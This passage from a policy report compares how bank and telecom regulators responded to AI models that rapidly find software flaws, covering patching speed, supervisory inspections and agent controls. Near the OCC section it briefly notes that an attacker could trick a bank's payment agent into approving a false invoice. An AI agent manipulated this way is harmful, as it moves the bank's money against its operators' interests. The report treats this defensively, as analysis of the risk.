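The letters overlap so heavily that a bank operating in several of these countries could answer most of them with one programme of work. It would begin with the board, because some of the hardest choices during a fast attack are business decisions. Crisanto and colleagues cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another. A security team that has to find an executive before it can disconnect a payment system would spend much of that time making phone calls.

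The Prudential Authority expects boards to make sure everyone knows beforehand who can order containment and recovery. Japan's Financial Services Agency wants top executives to go further and write down the conditions under which the bank would deliberately shut down a service, such as internet banking. A deliberate shutdown angers customers and may look like a failure, but a chief executive can defend it more easily if the regulator asked the bank to plan for one.

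Boards also need to know enough to question their managers. APRA studied a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025 and found that many boards lacked the technical knowledge to do this, and that boards relied too heavily on vendor presentations. ASIC wants directors to look at test results, audit findings and independent checks, and to be able to show why they are confident in their firm's defences. The British authorities also asked whether a firm has appropriate insurance.

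Buch asked banks to identify their third-party software and open-source components, because banks can't repair software they don't know they are running. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in an open-source library that unpacks compressed files. Copies of the library may be inside a bank's website, its document scanner and a payroll product from an outside supplier, while the bank's records list only those three products. Staff would then have to ask each supplier, or search each machine, before they could start repairs.

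Japan's authorities gave the most practical instructions on what to do first. They accepted that firms could not hire many more technicians within weeks, so they told firms to rank their services and start with important ones that face the internet. For those systems, a firm would check its software and network settings so that when a patch arrived, staff could quickly find the machines that needed it. It would also close unused network ports, remove surplus administrator accounts, install overdue patches and replace products that their makers no longer support. Firms can do all of this before anyone announces a new flaw, and it leaves attackers fewer ways in.

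### A flaw published the day after patching

Regulators expected a large number of patches. Crisanto and colleagues report that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company with early access to Mythos Preview, used the model to find about 2,000 bugs, around 400 of them high or critical severity. When such a bug is fixed in widely used software, each organisation that runs the software has to install the patch.

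CMORG, the British industry group that met in April, was the most specific about timing. Its June 2026 guidance suggests that firms may have to cut repair times from weeks to days, and in some cases to hours, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). The guidance is voluntary, and FIN's *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026) describes it as consolidating existing commentary from industry and public authorities.

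This would be a large change for a bank that installs patches on the first day of every month. Suppose that on 2 June, a software maker announces a flaw in the program that runs the bank's customer website and publishes a patch. By 3 June, attackers have used an AI model to compare the old and new versions of the program, find the flaw and write an exploit. If the bank installs the patch on 1 July, its website will have been open to attack for 28 days. Installing it within three days, by 5 June, would reduce that to two days. To avoid any exposure, the bank would have to install it within hours.

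The date in this example is unlucky, but flaws announced at random times during a 30-day cycle would still go unpatched for 15 days on average. OSFI warns that fixed patch cycles and periodic scans make it more likely that attackers will hit many institutions at nearly the same time.

Most banks that patch monthly also have an emergency process for severe flaws. They commonly judge severity by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates flaws from 0 to 10, and by whether a working exploit is known to exist. The Financial Services Agency considers this method increasingly unreliable, because attackers are making more use of low-scoring flaws and an exploit may appear immediately after a patch. An attacker can also take over a system by combining minor flaws, each of which could score too low for emergency treatment. For example, one flaw might reveal the user names of a bank's staff,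 another might allow unlimited password guesses, and a third might give an ordinary account the powers of an administrator.

South Africa's Prudential Authority told firms to rank flaws by how easily an attacker could exploit them, rather than count them. It also wants firms to treat "N-day" flaws, meaning those made public N days ago, as urgent. These flaws usually have patches, so firms can often prevent break-ins through them.

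Testing is the main obstacle to speed. If the bank in the example normally tests a patch for ten days, it cannot meet a three-day target however often it patches. The Financial Services Agency suggested that firms narrow their tests within reason, which here might mean testing only logins and payments, and warned that this may cause more system failures. OSFI also warned that frequent patching can cause outages. If each round of patches had a 1% chance of taking the website down, twelve rounds a year would cause an outage about once every eight years, while a round every three days would cause more than one a year. Smaller rounds should each be safer, so the real increase would probably be less steep, but patching could still cause more outages than attacks do.

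A bank that cannot patch a flaw in time can install a "virtual patch", a filter in front of its website that recognises and blocks attempts to use the flaw. The Financial Services Agency recommends these filters as a temporary measure, since they protect only the traffic that passes through them and may miss new variants of the attack. The bank can also divide its network into sections, so that an intruder who takes over the website cannot reach the payment system. Several of the letters recommend this segmentation, which helps against both known and undiscovered flaws.

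### Suppliers, backups and shared warnings

Outside suppliers would carry out many of these repairs. Buch reminded banks that they remain fully accountable for risks from technology services they outsource, and asked them to write faster patching into contracts. The Financial Services Agency told firms to check whether their maintenance contracts cover patching, and whether the supplier will do it at night and during holidays.

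The Japanese request also asked firms to confirm that suppliers have enough staff and to decide which systems can wait for repairs. If a flaw affects a product that many banks use, they will all call the same supplier at the same time, and it may not have enough staff to help them all quickly, even if each contract promises a quick repair. This planning is sensible, but it doesn't give the supplier more engineers, so one bank can't solve the problem by itself.

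APRA found that some firms depended heavily on one AI provider for several uses, and that few had tested a way to switch. It asked firms to trace their AI suppliers' own suppliers and to plan for the failure of a critical supplier. In a June speech, according to Crisanto and colleagues, APRA also warned of "sovereign access" risk, the risk that a foreign government's decision cuts a firm off from a model it relies on. The speech came twelve days after the US export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

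The HKMA particularly emphasized recovery because it thought successful break-ins would become more likely. It had already recommended that banks keep a secure tertiary data backup, a third copy of important data meant to survive an attack that destroys the main systems and the ordinary backup. In its circular, it told banks without one to reconsider their decision not to have one. Buch suggested exercises that simulate attackers exploiting a zero-day across much of the bank or disrupting a cloud provider. Such an exercise can reveal, for example, that the bank stores its recovery instructions on the system it is trying to recover.

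Regulators relied on both existing channels and new groups for sharing information. Japan referred firms to the country's financial information-sharing centre. Hong Kong created a task force of authorities, banks and cyber experts, partly because news of AI-driven threats was reaching different places at different times. Singapore's central bank formed a similar group with the country's banking association in July. APRA encouraged the few organisations with early access to frontier models to share what they learned. None of these steps requires a firm to disclose a flaw to its competitors.

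### Banks' own AI

The letters cover both attackers who use AI and the risks of a bank's own AI systems, which the bank's staff may handle separately. APRA's letter is mostly about the bank's own systems. It reports on the review from late 2025, before Mythos Preview was announced, and devotes one paragraph to Mythos and similar models. OSFI covered the two subjects in separate bulletins. Its July bulletin, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is about AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text. OSFI suggests giving each agent only the access it needs, logging what it does and requiring a person to approve high-risk actions.

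Regulators differed in how strongly they encouraged firms to use AI for defence. OSFI warned that institutions without AI-enabled defences could fall behind attackers who have them. ASIC told firms to strengthen the basics instead of waiting for advanced tools, though it also encouraged defensive AI where appropriate. Buch accepted AI tools for scanning if banks first assess the risks and keep people in charge. These positions are compatible, but they would lead firms to spend differently. A bank with hundreds of overdue patches probably gains more from installing them than from buying a model that finds more vulnerabilities.

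### What firms had done by September

The FCA's review of several firms, published in September 2026, supports that order of priorities. The law firm Linklaters reports that firms had tested frontier models on their own systems and found them most useful alongside specialist tools, human experts and thorough checks of the results. Without these, the models produced long lists of weaknesses that were technically possible but hard to confirm or rank.

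Several firms told the FCA that finding more flaws brought limited benefit if they could not process the results. Processing them put considerable pressure on the engineers who write fixes and on the procedures for approving changes to live systems. Models could also combine lower-rated flaws into new routes of attack, which encouraged firms to consider a flaw's possible effect on an important service as well as its severity score. Firms also mentioned their dependence on suppliers, cloud services and shared infrastructure.

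The review therefore suggests that firms most lacked the capacity to repair. Crisanto and colleagues similarly summarise the FCA as concluding that discovery was speeding up faster than firms' ability to respond. The evidence is largely firms' own descriptions, which can show where they felt pressure but not how long their systems stayed exposed. Firms that had already tested frontier models may also be better prepared than the rest.

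The FCA encouraged boards to be able to show who is responsible for the firm's use of frontier AI in security and how serious findings reach senior managers. It also wanted firms to anticipate bottlenecks before buying more scanning. In Australia, ASIC told firms to act at once. Three months later, in August, ASIC and APRA reported that participants at their industry roundtables thought the industry had to move from awareness of the risk to action.

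### Old rules at a faster pace

Crisanto and colleagues compared eleven jurisdictions, counting the EU separately from Germany and Spain, and found that authorities kept to existing rules and mainly pressed firms to carry them out more quickly. The comparison covers selected authorities and includes speeches and task forces as well as letters, so it is better evidence of what active regulators chose to do than of what regulators did worldwide.

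There were good reasons to rely on existing rules, which require firms to patch software, control access and prepare for recovery whichever model an attacker uses. A rule written around Mythos Preview in April would soon have been out of date, since Anthropic released a public model of the same class in June. The evidence was also incomplete. The Financial Services Agency cited AISI's uncertainty about attacks on well-defended systems, and the Prudential Authority told South African firms that there was no immediate crisis.

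Ordinary precautions would also have stopped many of the AI-assisted attacks seen so far. Crisanto and colleagues describe a campaign in which one attacker used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker took more than 150 gigabytes of data on as many as 195 million people. Standard measures, including patching and regularly changing passwords and access keys, could have dealt with many of the weaknesses involved. However, the attacker used older models, and the victims were not banks.

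New rules would also have taken time from the staff who do the repairs. Buch postponed the ECB's annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 to reduce such demands on staff. She also offered to consider delaying other supervisory work, case by case, where it would distract a bank's technology teams from the priorities in the letter.

One argument that the response was too weak is that if firms had not met the existing rules at the old pace, a reminder may not be enough to make them meet those rules faster. APRA reviewed some of the largest firms it supervises and found that their patching schedules did not consistently keep up with the threat. Buch asked banks to resolve findings still open from earlier inspections and a 2024 stress test. The European Supervisory Authorities' *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026) repeats the warning that old, unresolved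 weaknesses may become more serious, and adds that other authorities may set their expectations accordingly.

The regulators also mostly avoided specific deadlines. Japan gave firms about a month for its short-term measures and the ECB set a date for plans, but the clearest target for repair times came from CMORG's voluntary guidance. Words such as "promptly" and "timely" let a firm argue that a two-week repair is fast. They also make a later penalty harder to justify, because the regulator has to show what "timely" meant for that firm and that flaw. A letter to a bank also does not bind the company that writes its software, even when the whole sector is waiting for that company's patch.

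A fixed time limit for repairing every flaw would still be a poor remedy. It could make banks rush to patch minor systems while more dangerous combinations of flaws waited, and the FCA's review indicates that many repair teams were already stretched. Regulators could instead ask each bank how long serious flaws in its internet-facing systems go unrepaired, and compare the answers. That would measure progress without a new AI regime. The ECB is best placed to try this, since it asked all the large banks it supervises for plans by the same date and promised to analyse them together and share the conclusions.

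## How did bank supervisors change their own inspections?

Most of the financial regulators that responded to Mythos Preview wrote to firms, but the US federal bank regulators mainly changed their own examiners' work. As of 29 May, the US regulators had set no formal expectations for how banks should handle AI's effect on cyber risk (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*). By then they had postponed some cybersecurity examinations at the largest banks, while Germany's regulator was planning to inspect more often.

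### What a cyber examination involves

In a cyber examination, a regulator's staff check whether a bank's defences work as well as the bank claims. An examiner might pick 20 serious flaws from the past year and look at how long the bank took to repair each one. If the bank's policy allows 15 days but six of the repairs took more than 60, the examiner can record a "matter requiring attention", an official finding that the bank has to address.

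The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury, examines 961 banks that hold 67% of the country's bank assets (OCC, 2026). Of these banks, 54 have more than $10 billion in assets and 695 have less than $1 billion. The OCC also examines some companies that provide services to banks, often jointly with the Federal Reserve.

Examiners rate each bank's technology from 1, the best score, to 5. In August 2024, 33% of the large banks under the OCC had a 3 or worse, compared with about 4% of all its banks (OCC, 2024). Large banks have more complicated systems, and the agency pointed to old technology, deferred maintenance and underinvestment. It also partly credited supervisors for banks' relative resilience in July 2024, when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers around the world. That credit is weak evidence because the OCC was judging its own work, but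 the ratings suggest that examiners were finding real problems at the biggest banks.

### The pause at the largest US banks

*Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 20 May 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve and the OCC were pausing some cyber examinations of the largest banks. Its sources said the regulators wanted to give banks time to strengthen their systems while banks and regulators tested the new models. One source said the OCC was running its own trial of Mythos. The sources also said that examiners were still working with the banks on cyber issues and that a delay did not mean less oversight.

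All these sources were anonymous. The OCC declined to comment, and the Federal Reserve had no immediate comment. The article gives no start or end date for the pause and no count of the banks or examinations affected.

The best argument for the pause is that examinations and repairs compete for the same people. Jamie Dimon said in May that he thought JPMorgan had hundreds of people working full time on the problem. At several large banks, according to Noonan and colleagues, some of the initial panic had given way to a long to-do list after weeks of testing. An engineer collecting last year's patching records for an examiner has less time to install patches. A second reason for the pause is that, until the OCC had tried the model, its examiners would have had to judge banks' defences without knowing what the new attacks looked like.

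However, Mythos searches software for flaws, while an examiner also checks whether backups work, whether suppliers report incidents and whether anyone on duty at 3 a.m. has the authority to shut down a service. A bank could repair every flaw that Mythos found and still fail on all three. If the regulator moved an examination from June to December, a bank that could not restore its payment records from its backup might go six more months without knowing. An examiner is also independent of the bank, whereas the bank's own team decides what to test and what to tell the regulator.

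A short pause in a few examinations was probably reasonable, given that the banks had found so much to fix. An open-ended pause would be much harder to justify. In an earlier and broader pause, announced in October 2025, the OCC deferred all its fair lending examinations, which look for discrimination in lending, but only until 31 January, according to an internal email described in Bloomberg Law's *OCC Pauses Fair Lending Exams Even as It Probes ‘Debanking’* (2025). The ECB also set a new date when it postponed its technology questionnaire. Later reports show that US examiners continued to question banks about AI, but not whether the postponed cyber examinations have taken place.

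### Quick inspections in Germany and recovery tests at the ECB

BaFin, which supervises Germany's banks, insurers and securities markets, took nearly the opposite approach. On 12 May its president, Mark Branson, announced that a new division would carry out "IT spotlight" inspections (Sims, 2026, *Germany's finance watchdog to make targeted inspections amid 'substantial' AI risks*). These take far less time than full reviews, so BaFin can complete more of them and respond sooner to new developments and incidents. Branson also said that the financial industry could afford to spend more on cybersecurity.

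BaFin's reorganisation, which also covers financial crime, was due to begin on 1 July. A&O Shearman told clients to expect more frequent and more focused audits.

The benefit depends on what the inspectors choose to look at. If a full review took a team six weeks and a spotlight inspection took one, the team could visit six firms in the time one full review takes. It could ask all six how quickly they patch internet-facing systems and see whether one was unusually slow. But a firm whose backups don't work could still pass that inspection, because nobody checked them. Spotlight inspections are therefore better for following up a new threat across many firms than for judging whether any one firm is safe.

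In its 2024 cyber stress test, the ECB required 109 banks to show how they would respond if an attack got past all their defences and damaged the databases of their core systems. Of these, 28 also had to carry out an actual recovery. The test did not depend on how the attackers got in, so it remains useful now that AI models can find new ways in.

By October, the ECB and the Bank of England were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, according to unnamed sources in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). The supervisors worried that AI could seriously disrupt financial markets sooner than they had feared. An executive at a large European bank, also unnamed, saw a risk of major damage within six months.

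### AI questions in every US examination

Within weeks of the reported pause, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were discussing AI in every routine review of US banks, three people told Reuters, whose report is summarised in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026). The examiners asked mainly about AI that the banks themselves were using, especially in lending, checking customers' identities and screening payments for sanctions.

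Examiners asked what limits a bank had placed on each system, which staff could step in when it failed, and whether they could switch it off. They also asked how the bank would manage without a supplier that had been hacked, and whether an AI tool could draw on data it had no permission to use. A customer service assistant might, for example, combine a caller's account history with a confidential fraud file and reveal that the bank suspects the caller. At this stage, the regulators were mostly gathering facts and had not required any particular practice.

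The questions became more pointed in the autumn. Anand and colleagues reported on 13 October that three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed AI, whether they used AI agents for cyber defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. Earlier that month, CrowdStrike said that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. However, avoiding Chinese models does not protect a bank from hackers who use them.

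Examiners had little written guidance for these conversations. On 17 April, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, revised their guidance on model risk. This is the risk that a bank relies on a faulty model, such as a formula that underestimates how many borrowers will default. The new guidance left out AI agents and generative AI, which produces text or images. The OCC (2026) said the regulators would ask for information about banks' use of both. Two weeks later, Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve said regulators should assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future", according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

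### The OCC's guide for examiners

The OCC filled part of this gap on 4 November with a framework for examiners, announced in its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). James M. Gallagher, the agency's chief national bank examiner, signed the bulletin, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The OCC prepared the framework with AI's help, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

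The framework is an aid for examiners and creates no rules for banks. The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, but the law firm Morrison Foerster told clients that it shows what examiners may consider. The OCC also told examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If an AI system wrongly approves thousands of loans, for instance, the examiner should treat the result as credit risk.

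The framework has sixteen components on subjects such as privacy, testing and suppliers. The OCC groups them under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. It also offers an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers. The main principle is that controls can become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the factors a bank may weigh, including whether a decision can be reversed, how independently the system acts and what it has permission to do.

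The OCC's own example compares a simple agent that can start transactions with a sophisticated model that only helps staff to draft internal documents. The simple agent could be the riskier of the two. Suppose that it pays suppliers' invoices by following fixed rules:

| Question | Payment agent | Drafting model |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if it makes a mistake? | Money goes to the wrong account | A memo contains an error |
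| Can the bank undo the mistake? | Perhaps not, if the recipient has withdrawn the money | Yes, by correcting the memo |
| Does a person check the result first? | No | Yes, an employee reads each draft |
| What can it do by itself? | Move the bank's money | Produce text |
| How advanced is the technology? | Basic | Advanced |

The payment agent belongs in a higher tier on every row except the last, and the OCC gives the last row little weight. The bank could then choose between two kinds of human control. With a "human in the loop", an employee approves each payment before the agent sends it. With a "human on the loop", the agent sends payments by itself while an employee watches and can stop it. The second is faster, but it works only if the employee can spot a bad payment in time, which may be realistic at one payment a minute but not at a thousand.

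The bank could also reduce the risk by limiting the agent to payments of $500 to suppliers the bank had already approved. A mistake would then cost less and the bank would have a better chance of recovering the money, so lighter controls might be enough. This is a sensible way to classify AI systems because it still works when the technology changes. However, two banks can classify the same agent differently, and the OCC has set no standard that would require either to change its classification.

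The framework also does little to help an examiner judge whether a bank could withstand an attacker with a Mythos-class model, because it covers AI that banks use in their ordinary business. The two subjects overlap when an attacker targets the bank's own AI agents. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC suggests treating an agent's permissions as part of the bank's attack surface, meaning all the places where an attacker could try to get in. For example, an attacker could trick a payment agent into approving a false invoice without breaking into the payment system.

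### The dispute over examiners

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate's banking committee, argued that the government was weakening bank supervision just as the threat grew. In a 3 June letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), she said the government had cut the number of people who watch for cyber weaknesses. She cited a Federal Reserve plan from October 2025 to reduce its supervision staff by 30%, and the loss of nearly a third of the workforce at the cyber agency CISA. She also said the remaining examiners were losing the power to act on what they found.

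The second charge concerned a rule that the OCC and the FDIC had proposed in October 2025. It would narrow the definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice", for which regulators can act against a bank. Warren wrote that examiners would have to show that a cyber incident was "likely" to materially harm the bank's finances, not merely that an incident was possible or plausible.

Such a test works poorly for rare but very costly events. Suppose a flaw gives hackers a 5% chance each year of carrying out an attack that would cost a bank $2 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year, and a repair might cost far less, but an examiner who had to show that harm was likely would struggle to act before the attack. Warren made a similar point about flaws that have been discovered but not yet exploited, which Mythos finds in large numbers. She acknowledged that the proposal said cybersecurity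 deficiencies could count as unsafe practices.

The OCC and the FDIC defended the narrower standards they adopted on 27 August by saying examiners would concentrate on material financial risks instead of process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* that the standards also limit how far back examiners can look. Bowman, whom Warren accused of making similar changes at the Federal Reserve, said in May that regulators would keep telling banks about critical developments and refining their approach to cybersecurity.

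The defence has some merit, because British firms told the Financial Conduct Authority that their repair teams were already under pressure, and a finding about an incomplete form takes time from those teams. But cyber weaknesses often look like process problems until someone exploits them. Slow patching, for example, is a process failure that examiners discover through documentation. Much therefore depends on whether examiners are free to treat a bank's 60-day repair times as a material financial risk before hackers have caused a loss.

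The evidence on staffing is less conclusive. Warren gives figures for supervision staff and CISA as a whole, but not the number of cyber examiners who left. She also identifies no breach that a departed examiner would probably have prevented. The Federal Reserve announced its plan to cut staff more than five months before Mythos Preview, so the cuts were not a response to the model. But they make the pause in examinations harder to assess, because a regulator with fewer staff has another reason to postpone work.

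US supervision became lighter still in September. Up to 188 more community banks could qualify for an examination every 18 months instead of every year, a change that Congress had required in a housing law (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*). On 28 September, Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, announced a limit on how many days examiners can spend at a bank (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). In October, Warren urged the regulators to scrap the policies that make it harder to criticise banks, again citing AI (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

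Gould's limit may also conflict with a security measure that the regulators had adopted in July. A list of a large bank's unrepaired flaws would be valuable to hackers, and a copy on a regulator's computers gives them a second place to steal it from. OCC's *Agencies Issue Joint Statement on Handling of Highly Sensitive Information* (2026) describes the three regulators reviewing such material at the bank instead of copying it to their own systems. They also promised to notify banks within 72 hours if the data was compromised, according to *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026). But reading more documents on site takes more days at the bank, and OCC examiners now have a limited number of those days.

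## How have telecom regulators responded?

Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Ofcom, Britain's phone and broadband regulator, wrote to the companies it oversees. Telecom companies already had a legal duty to look for and reduce security risks, so Ofcom did not need a new rule. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had withdrawn its own attempt to impose a general security duty five months earlier.

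### Ofcom's letters of April 2026

On 21 April, Natalie Black, Ofcom's group director for infrastructure and connectivity, sent a letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), to the operators of essential services that Ofcom regulates. These companies run basic internet infrastructure, such as the exchanges where networks connect, while power and water companies answer to other regulators. Phone and broadband companies received a nearly identical letter the same week, also signed by Black, which ISPreview's *Ofcom Asks UK Telecoms Providers to Assess Security Risks of Frontier AI* (2026) reproduces.

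Black relied on government experts to describe the threat. She wrote that AISI had found Mythos Preview "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities than any model it had assessed before, and called this a clear escalation. She also cited a note on frontier AI from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and an open letter to business leaders from ministers Liz Kendall and Dan Jarvis. She offered no evidence specific to telecoms, such as a test on the systems that control a mobile network.

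Both letters told companies to assess the risks from frontier models, take appropriate action and follow the NCSC's advice. The only difference was that operators of essential services were to use the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, while phone and broadband companies were to use the government's Telecommunications Code of Practice. Black promised that Ofcom would contact companies to review their progress, but she set no deadline and did not ask for a reply. The European Central Bank, by contrast, later asked banks for action plans by a fixed date.

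### The duties behind the letters

Section 105A of the Communications Act 2003 requires telecom providers to take appropriate and proportionate measures to identify security risks, reduce them and prepare for incidents. Parliament strengthened these duties in the *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021*, which also requires Ofcom to seek to ensure that providers comply. Regulations from 2022 also require each provider to review its risks in writing at least once every 12 months.

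These rules can cover AI without mentioning it. Suppose a provider decided in 2025 to keep an old router in service until 2028 because its known flaws seemed too hard to exploit. A model that builds exploits easily undermines that reasoning, so the provider would have to reconsider its decision at the next yearly review, if not sooner.

In its second security report to the government, Ofcom (2026) counts 258 measures in the code of practice, due between March 2024 and March 2028. The code applies to the 38 providers with relevant turnover above £50 million. It is not binding, but Ofcom and the courts must take it into account. Smaller providers have the same basic duties but are not expected to follow the code. When Black referred companies to the code in April 2026, some measures were not due for almost two more years.

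Ofcom had also found gaps in the measures that were due or nearly due. About half of the seven largest providers were likely to miss the dates for controlling who can log in to important systems. More than half seemed to find it uneconomic or impractical to test new equipment properly before signing a contract. Ofcom concluded from an earlier set of incidents that some providers had not applied patches promptly, which had let attackers in. Providers had also made progress. Around half of the largest regularly checked that they could restore their backups, and providers were keeping better track of equipment that its makers no longer supported.

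Telecom companies also depend heavily on one another. Some mobile brands own no masts and rent capacity from a larger operator. Ofcom found that several of these brands trusted the larger operator's security too readily. Ericsson and Nokia dominate the UK market for the core systems that run mobile networks, so a flaw in one of their products could expose several operators at once.

The yearly written review is the most obvious place for a provider to record what it has done about frontier AI, but Ofcom has since found that many of these reviews were poor. *Ofcom UK probe O2 Business over missing security compromise assessments* (Jackson, 2026) summarises an open letter from Ofcom about what providers had sent it. Almost all had identified some risks, but many had scattered the information across several documents, and some had not adequately considered emerging threats or suppliers. Daisy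 Communications, which trades as O2 Business, could not supply a written assessment for either 2024 or 2025.

Ofcom opened an investigation into Daisy on 27 November 2026 and has not concluded that the company broke the rules. The missing assessments predate Mythos Preview, so they don't indicate whether Daisy acted on Black's letter. But Ofcom was asking companies to add a new danger to their assessment process, and at least one company may not have had such a process.

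### Nine cyber incidents in a year

Providers must report significant security compromises to Ofcom. The legal definition covers ordinary breakdowns, such as a flooded exchange, as well as attacks. Ofcom received 625 reports in the year to September 2025, of which 616 concerned breakdowns and 9 concerned cyberattacks, compared with 8 cyberattack reports the year before. Four of the nine probably did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting.

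The low figure could mean that British networks are well defended, that providers fail to notice intruders, or that they notice intruders but do not report them. Ofcom did not know which, and said it was doing further work to find out whether the figure was accurate.

There is some evidence that the figure is too low. Providers must report "pre-positioning", in which an attacker gains a foothold that could be used to cause serious harm later, but Ofcom had found that they were less aware of this duty. It also found that some major providers needed to improve how they search their own networks for intruders. These gaps matter because Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked group, has spied on telecom networks in about 80 countries. Customers are less likely to notice and complain about spying than an outage, because spies try to keep the network working.

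Nine reports a year would also give Ofcom poor warning of AI-assisted attacks. If incidents occurred independently at an average of nine a year, chance alone would produce 13 or more in about one year out of eight. Cyber reports could therefore rise by almost half without Ofcom being able to tell whether the underlying rate had changed. Reports also come only after an attack has succeeded, and the victim may not know whether the attacker used AI.

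Existing guidance requires providers to report urgent incidents within three hours and follow up within 72 hours, according to Conventus Law's *UK revised telecoms security guidance* (2026). If hackers used a new model to shut down a network, Ofcom would probably hear about it the same day. It is much less likely to hear about a quiet intrusion or a dangerous flaw that nobody has yet exploited.

On 19 October 2026 the UK government proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Further legislation and an industry consultation would have to follow, so the amendment will not produce new data quickly.

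### The consultation on incident reports

Ofcom consulted on new reporting guidance from 12 May to 4 August 2026. It had planned this consultation before Mythos Preview, although the timing makes it look like a response, and had announced it in the security report it sent to the government in December 2025. Most of the proposals concern mobile outages. The table draws on CMS's *Ofcom consults on updated telecoms security incident reporting guidance* (2026).

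| Subject | Existing approach | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile incidents | Each operator uses its own definition of a major failure | Common thresholds for customers, cell sites and duration |
| Rural coverage | Single-site failures usually go unreported | Report any rural site that is down for eight hours |
| Most serious category | 3 million user-hours lost | 1.5 million user-hours lost |
| Assessment notices, which let Ofcom inspect and test | Mainly for suspected problems | Part of routine supervision |
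| Formal requests for information | About every nine months | About every twelve months |

An outage that cut off 500,000 customers for three hours would reach the new threshold for the most serious category. An intruder who has not cut off any customers would not meet that threshold. CMS reports that Ofcom also proposed to clarify when providers must report pre-positioning, which is more relevant to AI-assisted hacking. According to Conventus Law, Ofcom intends to state that providers must report an incident with a significant effect even if it falls below every numerical threshold.

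The change to assessment notices may matter more than any threshold. An inspector who examines a provider's systems can find an unpatched server before an attacker does, without relying on the provider's own account. Ofcom's written requests have been a slow way to learn about security. On 10 August 2026, Ofcom opened cases against two network companies over their answers to requests it had sent on 23 June 2025 (Ofcom's *Investigation into Zayo Group UK Limited* (2026) and Ofcom's *Investigation into Tata Communications (UK) Limited* (2026)).

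On 2 September, Ofcom still listed the consultation as closed and awaiting a decision, according to Metricell's *Ofcom is changing how mobile network incidents are reported* (2026). Ofcom had planned to publish a final statement in the autumn, but none was found.

### Do security rules slow down AI defences?

Ofcom's June strategy on AI (Ofcom, 2026) describes an inquiry into how telecom and internet infrastructure companies use AI for cyber defence and whether regulation, including Ofcom's own rules, discourages them from doing so. The concern is that security rules require companies to understand and closely oversee their controls, which is difficult if an AI system makes decisions that its operators cannot fully explain.

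Suppose an AI agent detects an intruder at 3 a.m. and can disconnect the affected equipment within seconds. A provider that must control every change to its network may require an engineer to approve the disconnection first, which could give the intruder another half hour. But the engineer might also prevent a serious mistake. Ofcom's security report mentions at least one provider that accidentally blocked legitimate traffic while defending against an attack, and on a phone network that traffic could include emergency calls.

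Ofcom thought AI tools were becoming more trustworthy, partly because they hallucinate (invent facts) less often, but said that problems remained. It planned to use what it learned to develop its own policy and inform the government's. The government's revisions to the code of practice may provide some clarification, since they include guidance on network automation and secure machine learning, according to Technology's Legal Edge.

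The inquiry fits Ofcom's general policy of intervening as little as possible and regulating results rather than particular technologies. There is a good case for it here, because a provider that wrongly believes the rules forbid an AI tool may forgo a useful defence. A clear statement of what the rules already allow could correct that belief without weakening the rules. If the rules do require a person to approve each action, Ofcom and the government face a harder choice between a faster response and a lower risk of self-inflicted outages.

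### The FCC's voluntary approach

In January 2025, after the Salt Typhoon break-ins, the FCC claimed broader power over network security by ruling that a 1994 wiretapping law required phone companies to secure their networks generally. It also proposed further rules. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), which a new majority adopted on 20 November, rescinded the ruling and withdrew the proposal. One commissioner, Anna Gomez, dissented.

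The 1994 law requires carriers to let the authorities carry out lawful wiretaps in a certain part of the network. The majority's first argument, a legal one, was that the earlier commission had stretched this law to cover how carriers manage the whole network. If the majority is right, a court might have struck down the duty as soon as the FCC tried to enforce it. Ofcom does not have this problem, because Parliament explicitly wrote the duty into law.

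The majority's second argument was that cooperation works better. Carriers had agreed to patch vulnerable equipment faster, review who has access to their systems, search harder for intruders and share more information. These are also sensible measures against AI-assisted hacking, and carriers can adopt them without waiting for a rule. However, the FCC based its description of these commitments on a letter filed by the industry's lawyers, and the industry's trade associations had asked it to overturn the ruling. The FCC can also do little to enforce a voluntary promise.

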